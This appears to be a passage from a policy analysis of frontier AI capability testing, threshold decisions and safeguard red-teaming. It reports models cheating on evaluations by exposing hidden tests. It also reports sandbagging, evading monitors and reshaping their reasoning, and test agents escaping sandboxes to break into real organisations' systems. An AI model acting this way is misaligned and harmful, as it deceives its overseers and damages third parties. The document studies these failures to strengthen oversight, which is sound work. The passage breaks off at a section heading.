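OpenAI's framework describes any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. A model that passes a fair test can do the task, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right prompt, tool or number of attempts. OpenAI points out that scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving after the test, while the model may stay on the market for a long time. Attackers also outnumber testers, and only one attacker has to find a better method.

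Testers can allow for this by adding a margin, which means acting before the score reaches the threshold. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online checklist from 2024, recommends sometimes accounting for future advances in elicitation. It is hard to choose the size of the margin. Anthropic abandoned its early sixfold margin, and METR (2024) designed its example testing protocol to avoid excessive caution. Too large a margin imposes expensive protections on harmless models, which makes companies less willing to keep the rule.

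A company can set the margin by retesting one of its old models with new tools. Suppose an older model scored 30% at release and scores 45% a year later with better scaffolds. If the threshold is 50%, a new model that scores 40% today could plausibly pass it within a year without further training. Newer models may gain more or less from better tools than older ones did, but this estimate is at least based on evidence.

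In its framework, OpenAI promises to account for the uncertainty and to reassess its tests "as needed". It gives no date or figure, so an outsider could not easily show that the company had reassessed them too late.

A model's score is a lower bound on its ability only if its successes are real. Cheating can push a score above the model's true ability, and so can contamination, which OpenAI suspected on ExploitBench.

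### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is how long a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it isn't how long the model can run. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and got three very different results, depending on how it scored cheating.

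METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol found a way to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main weakness |
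|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model gets credit for work it did not do |

METR considers none of the three figures robust. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the longest of METR's tasks take a person about a day, so both higher estimates extrapolate far beyond anything the model attempted.

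The standard rule is the most sensible of the three for judging whether a model can do ordinary programming, but it can understate a dangerous ability. A model that could do the work may still cheat because cheating is quicker. And in a test of hacking ability, getting around the rules can be the skill testers want to measure. Testers should close the loophole and run the task again before deciding how to count the result.

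Suppose a company had promised to act once a model reached a time horizon of 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. A company that hadn't fixed the scoring rule in advance could choose the one that gave the result it wanted. Even under the standard rule, the interval extends to 40 hours, so the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

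METR still concluded that the model was not significantly better than the best existing ones at software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's own measurement could not settle the question, so this conclusion, though reasonable, depends on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the assumption that the model followed the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

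METR believes that the wording of the task and the instructions in the scaffold also affect how often a model cheats. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its system card for GPT-5.6, so METR's set-up was not the only cause.

### Awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Testers look for signs of such recognition in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. GPT-5.5, an older model, did so in 27.7% at the lower of these settings. Apollo saw little misbehaviour in most of its tests of Astra, but given this awareness and the short testing period, it concluded that low rates were not substantial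 evidence about the model's alignment.

One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue each one with simulated tools. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had voiced awareness, the reduction was similar, at 57%.

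This check is useful, but it can remove only the cases where a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. It also concerns how a model behaves, whereas a capability threshold depends on what a model can do. For capability tests, the main danger is that a model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

### Sandbagging

*OpenAI's Safety overview (2026)*, published with Astra in September, reports that the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in tests, when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Even monitors designed to look for sandbagging did not detect it.

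The finding comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. It shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed, and OpenAI did not report that Astra had chosen to sandbag in a real capability test. However, the system card also describes some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew a monitor was present, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not done. In one test, just telling Astra about the monitor made it write much less of its reasoning.

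Sandbagging is hard to detect from a model's actions because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one, so monitors rely on the chain of thought to infer the model's intentions. Astra has far more control over its chain of thought than earlier models. When OpenAI instructed models to write their reasoning in a particular way, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of medium length. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in only 16.1% of them, and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

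OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside text about something else. The company infers that the model can evade monitors mainly on tasks it can complete without writing out its reasoning. This is less reassuring about sandbagging than about most misbehaviour, because failing a task on purpose may take much less reasoning than completing it.

In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR added that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra partly fits that description, with about half as many serious flags and a less revealing chain of thought. But better alignment would also explain the drop in flags, and OpenAI found that Astra's actions,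 taken alone, were easier to monitor than its predecessor's. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so the drop should be less reassuring than it would have been in a model that was easier to monitor.

If a model can sandbag undetected, testers can't confirm that better elicitation has overcome the problem. That leaves OpenAI's other option, which is to set a cautious upper limit on the score. Testers can base that limit on harmless tasks that need similar skills. If a model excels at repairing complicated software but fails to find simple flaws in it, testers have reason to suspect sandbagging and could use its score on the repair tasks as the limit.

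A scaling commitment can turn these precautions into a testing standard (the figures are invented):

> We test a helpful-only version of the checkpoint we intend to release, with the best scaffold that we or our outside testers have. Each task gets 60 attempts. We keep doubling the budget until a doubling raises the score by less than two percentage points. Two people who did not run the test read every success and a random tenth of the failures. We publish three scores, one counting cheating as failure, one counting it as success, and one leaving it out. If these scores fall on different sides of the threshold, we close the loopholes and repeat the test, and we treat the model as over the threshold until we finish. We retest every six months, with the newest tools, for as long as the model is available.

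Sixty failures in a row on a task would indicate a success rate of at most about 5%. The rule on cheating would have stopped a company from choosing among METR's three figures. The last sentence replaces "as needed" with a date.

### When the test itself does harm

Good elicitation makes a test more dangerous, because testers remove a model's safeguards, give it powerful tools and let it keep trying problems it has failed to solve. In July 2026, a test conducted this way led to a real attack on Hugging Face.

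OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company was testing the model on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, in sandboxes that were not supposed to have internet access. Agents running the model exploited previously unknown flaws in a software service that the sandboxes shared. They used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for solutions to their tasks. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

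The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents that took part in the attack were mainly those that used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning effort. Most already had the correct answer but expected the grading program to also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

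OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity. One of its teams noticed the agents' messages and their forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. When the shared service failed in early July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing, but the leaders handling the failure didn't know how significant the messages were. The company linked its models to the breach on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

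OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. All six involved tests by Irregular. Anthropic and Irregular had both believed that the test environment was closed, but it had internet access, although the models were told in the prompt that it didn't.

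Each of the three models involved responded differently to signs that its targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 realised that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems ran the package.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, after it had already broken in.

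Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. The models had no classifiers or monitoring to block misuse, but still had their usual safety training. A helpful-only version, which gives testers a better measure of ability, might have shown even less restraint.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account fits the evidence better, because the open connection explains how the models reached real systems but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached one.

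The review also shows why checking a sample of transcripts is not enough. With six such runs in 141,006, a tester who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

### Changes to isolation and monitoring

Both companies paused some of their testing and then resumed it under stricter rules. OpenAI is moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls meant to stop a single compromised service from giving a model internet access. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all tests and reinforcement learning that use tools. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

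By October, the system had several layers, according to Business Today. One detects patterns in a model's internal activity, a second has other models review its reasoning and actions, and a third has AI agents investigate complete transcripts. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI had studied that incident closely while improving its monitors. A new incident in September is better evidence. Isolation failed again when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. The system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so this time OpenAI found out while the run was still under way.

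When a model tries to escape a test environment, a classifier that Anthropic built blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. Under these rules, the test environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before each evaluation. Testers also confirm that each task is solvable, monitor runs as they happen, and have the model try to escape under close supervision.

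Under another of Anthropic's rules, the prompt should tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that there is none. AISI's simulated tests of Astra suggest that an explicit limit can greatly reduce violations. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. But testers often run thousands of attempts, and at the lower rate they should still expect about four violations per thousand.

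OpenAI also built a test of whether a model facing an impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Its launch page for Astra reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while Astra never did. The system card describes a test with the same purpose, in which Astra often considered in its reasoning whether the task was deliberately impossible. Astra may therefore have held back partly because it suspected it was being tested.

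Safer tests can also be less accurate. AISI used simulated tools so that nothing real could be harmed, but Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes found errors in the simulation. Real internet access would make a test more realistic, but it would also make any accident more serious. In an earlier test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 real internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

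The new monitors can also lower scores. A hacking test rewards a model for probing its surroundings, so a monitor that ends the run at the first suspicious step may stop an attempt that would have succeeded within the rules. Testers should report the stopped runs separately and repeat them in a better-isolated environment, because counting them as failures would make the model look less capable than it is.

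## Deciding whether a threshold has been reached

Test scores rarely settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Someone has to compare them with a description such as "significant help" or "many hardened systems", and the evidence is often inconclusive. How a company handles unclear results matters as much as where it sets the threshold.

### From scores to a decision

OpenAI sets a score before testing a model. A model that reaches it may have crossed the threshold, so the company looks more closely. Staff gather the evidence in a capabilities report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's top leadership can overrule the group's recommendation about a model, but the group itself approves the threat models on which the thresholds are based.

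Setting the score in advance keeps a company from seeing the results first and then choosing a score its model didn't reach. But a lower result shouldn't end the inquiry. Mythos 5, for example, missed the score Anthropic considered notable on one biology task only because it wrote shorter answers.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a threshold has been reached. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. These powers let the trust question a determination but not reverse it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

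If OpenAI's leaders rejected their advisers' view, or Anthropic's two decision-makers disagreed, outsiders would probably learn of it only if someone inside told them.

### The cost of each error

A company can fail to notice that a dangerous model has crossed a threshold and release it without the promised safeguards, or it can impose unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model. Guarding against one error makes the other more likely, so the company has to weigh how harmful each would be when it sets its decision rule.

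Suppose that missing a crossing costs 20 times as much as a false alarm (an invented ratio), and let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold:

- Expected cost of treating the model as below the threshold: 20 × p
- Expected cost of treating it as over the threshold: 1 × (1 − p)
- The two costs are equal when 20p = 1 − p, so p = 1/21 ≈ 4.8%

The company should therefore treat the model as over the threshold whenever the probability is above about 5%. A company that waited until it was 95% sure would be treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss.

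This is a good reason for developers to ask whether they can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, rather than whether they can prove that it has. Proof is also hard to get because developers can test a weapons threshold only with harmless stand-ins.

The 5% figure depends heavily on the ratio. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 17%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off is about 1%. The ratio also depends on the response. An unnecessary classifier annoys some legitimate users, while an unnecessary halt in training could delay work by months. With the same evidence, a company could reasonably add the classifier and keep training.

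Companies don't bear the two costs equally, either. They pay for false alarms themselves, in lost sales and delayed research, while most of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would wait too long. A drafter can reduce this problem by fixing the probabilities beforehand (the figures are invented):

> Before we decide whether a model has reached the threshold, three people who did not work on it each write down the probability that it has. At least one of them is from outside the company. If the average is above 5%, we apply the release safeguards. If it is above 25%, we also stop training that builds on the model. We publish the three figures with our decision. A designation under this clause ends only when a study that we described in advance brings the average to 5% or below.

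The three figures would still be opinions, and a company could pick people it expected to give low ones. But over many decisions, outsiders could compare the figures with later evidence and see whether they tended to be too low.

### Precautionary designations

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that testers had found the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. Anthropic did rule out a need for ASL-4, the next level of protection.

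OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High for biology without definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cyberattacks, again as a precaution. The company made a firm determination about Astra less than a month after its precautionary designation.

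A precautionary designation lets a company add protections before it has decided what the evidence shows. But once the safeguards are in place, the company has little reason to pay for a study that might show they are unnecessary, so it may never determine whether the model reached the threshold. More than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still found it hard to be fully confident that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1.

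Anthropic has also tried applying a safeguard without first determining whether a model has reached the threshold. Under its older policy, if a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had identified and reduced the most pressing misalignment risks. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This approach works well for a report, which takes relatively little work, but no company would agree to halt training for every new model on the same basis.

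Anthropic has not always taken precautions when unsure whether a model had reached a threshold. It added protections to Opus 4 because it was unsure, but in 2026 it classified models as below CB-2 and below its research threshold while calling both judgements uncertain. Anthropic may have been more confident in the later cases, but the higher thresholds also call for more expensive protections, which gives a company more reason to decide, when in doubt, that a model falls below them.

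### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

AI companies use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, which can help build the next model. If that model is better at research, its successor may arrive sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round would leave less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next.

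Anthropic's policy has two tests for this danger, and a model that meets either one has reached the threshold. A model meets the replacement test if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, that the model did not seem close to meeting this test.

The pace test looks at improvement across successive models. As Zinner explains, it has four conditions:

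- AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two years at baseline.
- This holds against both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation of the company's own research could plausibly explain much of the doubling, as opposed to hiring or extra computing power.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

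"Doubling" refers to the pace of progress, which can differ greatly from researchers' productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Those figures came from interviews and informal polls, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. But even if they were accurate, overall progress could rise much less. Suppose that staff work accounts for 55% of the time it takes to improve a model and waiting for computers accounts for the other 45%:

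- Time needed when staff work 12 times as fast: 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50 of the original time
- Overall acceleration: 1 ÷ 0.50 = 2 times

A threshold based on doubled productivity would therefore have triggered much earlier than one based on doubled progress.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement requires a much larger acceleration. A model reaches it by acting as a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A company that had doubled its pace would take 10 weeks, which is well below Critical on that measure.

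### How close Anthropic was

In its first public Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research was low. In May, METR (2026) published an outside review of that argument and expected Anthropic to update the public report afterwards. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in its August report, but with less confidence, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post on the blog ai.rud.is (2026). Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had become too easy to distinguish between models.

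Anthropic also reported in August that leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than twofold. It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but believed its models had become a key reason the faster trend continued.

METR reviewed a private version of the same report and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. That factor is below two by only 0.03 of a year's progress, or about 11 days, and no measurement of AI progress is precise enough for such a small difference to matter.

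METR therefore found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Given these views, the threshold counts as not reached if the company must prove a crossing, but probably counts as reached if the company must rule one out. Suppose the researchers' leaning meant a 30% chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Waiting would minimise the expected harm only if missing a crossing were less than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm (0.70 ÷ 0.30).

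METR also examined how much AI R&D at Anthropic had accelerated by October. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They studied internal test scores, computing budgets and forecasts, and conducted about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

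METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recent internal models raised this estimate from about 1.7. Outsiders therefore could not have calculated it from public models alone.

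Treating the interval as a rough probability distribution on a logarithmic scale gives the chance that the true factor was at least two:

- Distance from 1.9 to 2: ln(2 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 0.051
- Standard error, from the upper half of the interval: ln(2.8 ÷ 1.9) ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.198
- Distance in standard errors: 0.051 ÷ 0.198 ≈ 0.26, which leaves about a 40% chance of a factor of two or more

Anthropic's three other conditions must also hold. If each independently had a 50% chance, the overall probability would be 0.40 × 0.5^3 ≈ 5%, about the cut-off in the earlier example. The actual figure was probably higher, because METR thought AI was likely responsible for most of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it warned that it might have missed one.

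Rodriguez puts METR's best guess for AI's share of the extra progress at about 80%. If Anthropic now makes one extra year of progress each year, AI would contribute 0.8 years of that. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times the baseline, but the policy requires only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling.

The best remaining argument against a crossing is that the second baseline, the fastest progress without AI, may be higher than the old pace. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. If those causes alone had sustained 1.2 times the old pace (an invented figure), progress at 1.9 times the old pace would be only about 1.6 times the second baseline. The choice of baseline could therefore change the answer more than another month of test results. Benchmarks also measure well-specified tasks, and progress on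 these may not carry over to the open-ended work that research requires.

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's findings but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

### Three filings and a system card

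The determination appeared in documents for Anthropic's share offering. In *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, Saini and Wang reported on the first public filing, which Anthropic made on 26 October. Zinner compared that filing with its two amendments.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original prospectus | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
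| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed such an acceleration in the past and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the last filing, Anthropic also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The system card from the previous day states that the model did not exceed it, so the removal doesn't mean Anthropic had designated one. The pace test is awkward to apply in a single model's system card because it depends on the speed of improvement across many models.

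The argument for acting on expectations is that measurements lag behind progress. Benchmark scores began rising faster around October 2025, but Anthropic made its determination about 13 months later. By then, at METR's estimated pace, the company had made as much progress as would have taken roughly two years at the old rate. Not all of that progress came from AI, but a company that waits for a clear trend will already have built the models that produced the trend.

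Forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies speed up too.

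A commitment could protect such information by delaying the publication of forecasts. The company could give each forecast to an outside reviewer on the day of the determination and promise to publish it a year later. Rivals would learn little of immediate use, and readers could still check whether the company had expected a doubling and whether it happened.

Anthropic had a legal reason to disclose the finding in its prospectus, because a company selling shares can be sued for omitting an important risk. The finding should make the company more careful, but it could also help sell shares, since investors may see faster research as good news. In his review of the prospectus, Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan.

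### What Anthropic has done since

On 12 November, two days after the determination, Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and what meeting the threshold would imply. McCandlish had promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security measures it would take. No clear public evidence shows that Anthropic has changed how it trains or uses its models because of the determination.

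The policy's plans for this point include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, a state Anthropic calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments, which would look inside models as well as test them under attack. Risk Reports are supposed to describe progress on this work and undergo outside review.

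These plans address a danger described in Anthropic's filing, that people could lose the ability to understand and control parts of the company's research as AI does more of it. An outsider judging whether Anthropic kept its word should therefore look for evidence that by 10 November the monitoring covered the models doing the research, including unreleased ones. If Anthropic starts building the system only after the determination, it will have lost the lead time that acting on a forecast was supposed to provide.

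## Red-teaming the safeguards

Once a company decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has to find out whether its safeguards hold. Testers try to get past the safeguards, whereas in elicitation they remove them. For Astra, OpenAI identifies two dangers that the safeguards must contain: people misusing the model, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. The second danger exists inside the company as well as after release.

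OpenAI used to test its safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model to see whether the score dropped, but now calls this a "flawed approach". The questions in a capability test are undisguised, so refusals show only that the safeguards block people who don't disguise what they want.

### From a stated harm to a pass mark

Testing starts from a statement of what the safeguards must prevent. For Astra, they must stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. This standard closely follows the wording of the Critical threshold. A jailbreak that produced only lesser help would not breach it, even if OpenAI's other rules forbid that help.

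The company then lists its layers of protection and matches them to the ways harm could happen. Under OpenAI's framework, every plausible known route to misuse needs at least one of three arguments: that users can't get the ability out of the model, that monitoring will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access can be trusted. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers for its ASL-3 protections: limits on access, classifiers that screen messages immediately, slower monitoring that examines answers in more depth, and a procedure for finding new jailbreaks and retraining the classifiers against them.

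The company also needs to know which traffic each layer covers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Red-teamers could have attacked those classifiers throughout that period without discovering the gap.

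Next, the company decides who will attack the safeguards, for how long and with what access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government red-teamers the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Ordinary attackers don't get the scores, but they can keep trying for as long as the model is on the market, so the extra access makes up for some of the time that testers lack.

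A company should set the pass mark for its safeguards before red-teaming begins. OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose a measure for each safeguard and a level it must reach, but doesn't specify any levels. The overall standard is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff present their evidence and an estimate of the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards insufficient. It also considers how much danger other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's leadership can accept the remaining risk, so in practice it decides what counts as sufficient after hearing its advisers.

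The standard is least developed for the most dangerous models, those rated Critical. The framework's examples of safeguards and tests are for models rated High. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still using the same version when it gave Astra that rating. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and described many of them, but the framework had no Critical standard that outsiders could compare the description with.

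### Refusal rates and repeated attempts

The simplest measure is the refusal rate. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt against Astra has an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent:

- Chance that all ten attempts fail: 0.915^10 ≈ 0.41
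- Chance of at least one success in ten attempts: 1 − 0.41 ≈ 0.59

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of at least one success is over 99%.

Real jailbreak attempts are not independent of one another. As with repeated capability tests, some jailbreaks may always work and others never, so repeating one that fails gains nothing. An attacker who finds one that works can keep using it until the company fixes the weakness. Attackers also learn from refusals, and the company learns from the attacks. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from accounts the company considers high-risk, so later attempts can become harder.

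The calculated 59% chance is therefore not a forecast. The refusal rate appears to cover only the model's own refusals, and a real attacker would also face classifiers and monitoring. But OpenAI chose the jailbreaks for the test, and attackers can invent new ones.

A test that uses only single messages can also be too easy. In advice on safety testing published in November 2026, Anthropic warned that a model "that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). It recommends testing whole conversations.

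### Severity, effort and false alarms

Jailbreaks differ in how much harm they make possible. A universal jailbreak works on many requests with little or no change, so it is far more useful for a long project than one that answers a single question. Anthropic created a severity scale for its 2026 bounty on cyber jailbreaks. According to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the scale is based on how easily others could discover a jailbreak or build it into a tool, and how many of the model's abilities it unlocks. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system, which would let outsiders compare results between developers.

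Testers also measure how many hours or messages it takes to find a jailbreak. No company can prove that a jailbreak doesn't exist, but it can show that skilled people failed to find one after a stated amount of work. A promise about the effort required is therefore more realistic than a claim that the safeguards are unbreakable.

False alarms limit how strict a safeguard can be, since a model that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that the company's improved classifiers refused 0.05% of real traffic. That rate would be harder to reach in cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests look alike. Anthropic decided to block penetration testing and other high-risk security work in Claude Fable 5 until it had a better way to give only legitimate users access, although it recognised that security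 professionals do such work every day. Those professionals face a false alarm rate close to 100% on some tasks, even if the average across all users is low.

### Bounties from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn what to block from a written set of rules. In early automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. Human red-teamers who attacked a prototype failed to find a universal jailbreak.

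A public challenge in February 2025 brought in many more attackers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal one, and the other two needed several separate jailbreaks. The public challenge tested a different version from the private one, so the results aren't directly comparable. They still show why a company shouldn't treat one group's failure to break its safeguards as proof of safety.

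Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later bounty, in which the company invited researchers to attack classifiers it had not yet released. Testing before release is better because the company can fix weaknesses before customers can exploit them. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards covers this kind of testing, along with automated tests, human attacks on earlier classifiers and trials of its rapid response to new jailbreaks.

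By January 2026, red-teamers had spent over 1,700 hours attacking the improved system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence of progress, but the test was lenient. The system would still have passed if a jailbreak had produced seven full answers, which might be enough to cause serious harm.

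Some bug bounties don't test a model's safeguards. Anthropic also runs one that covers flaws in its infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks. Anyone checking a company's promise to "run a bug bounty" needs to know which kind the company means.

### People against an automated attacker

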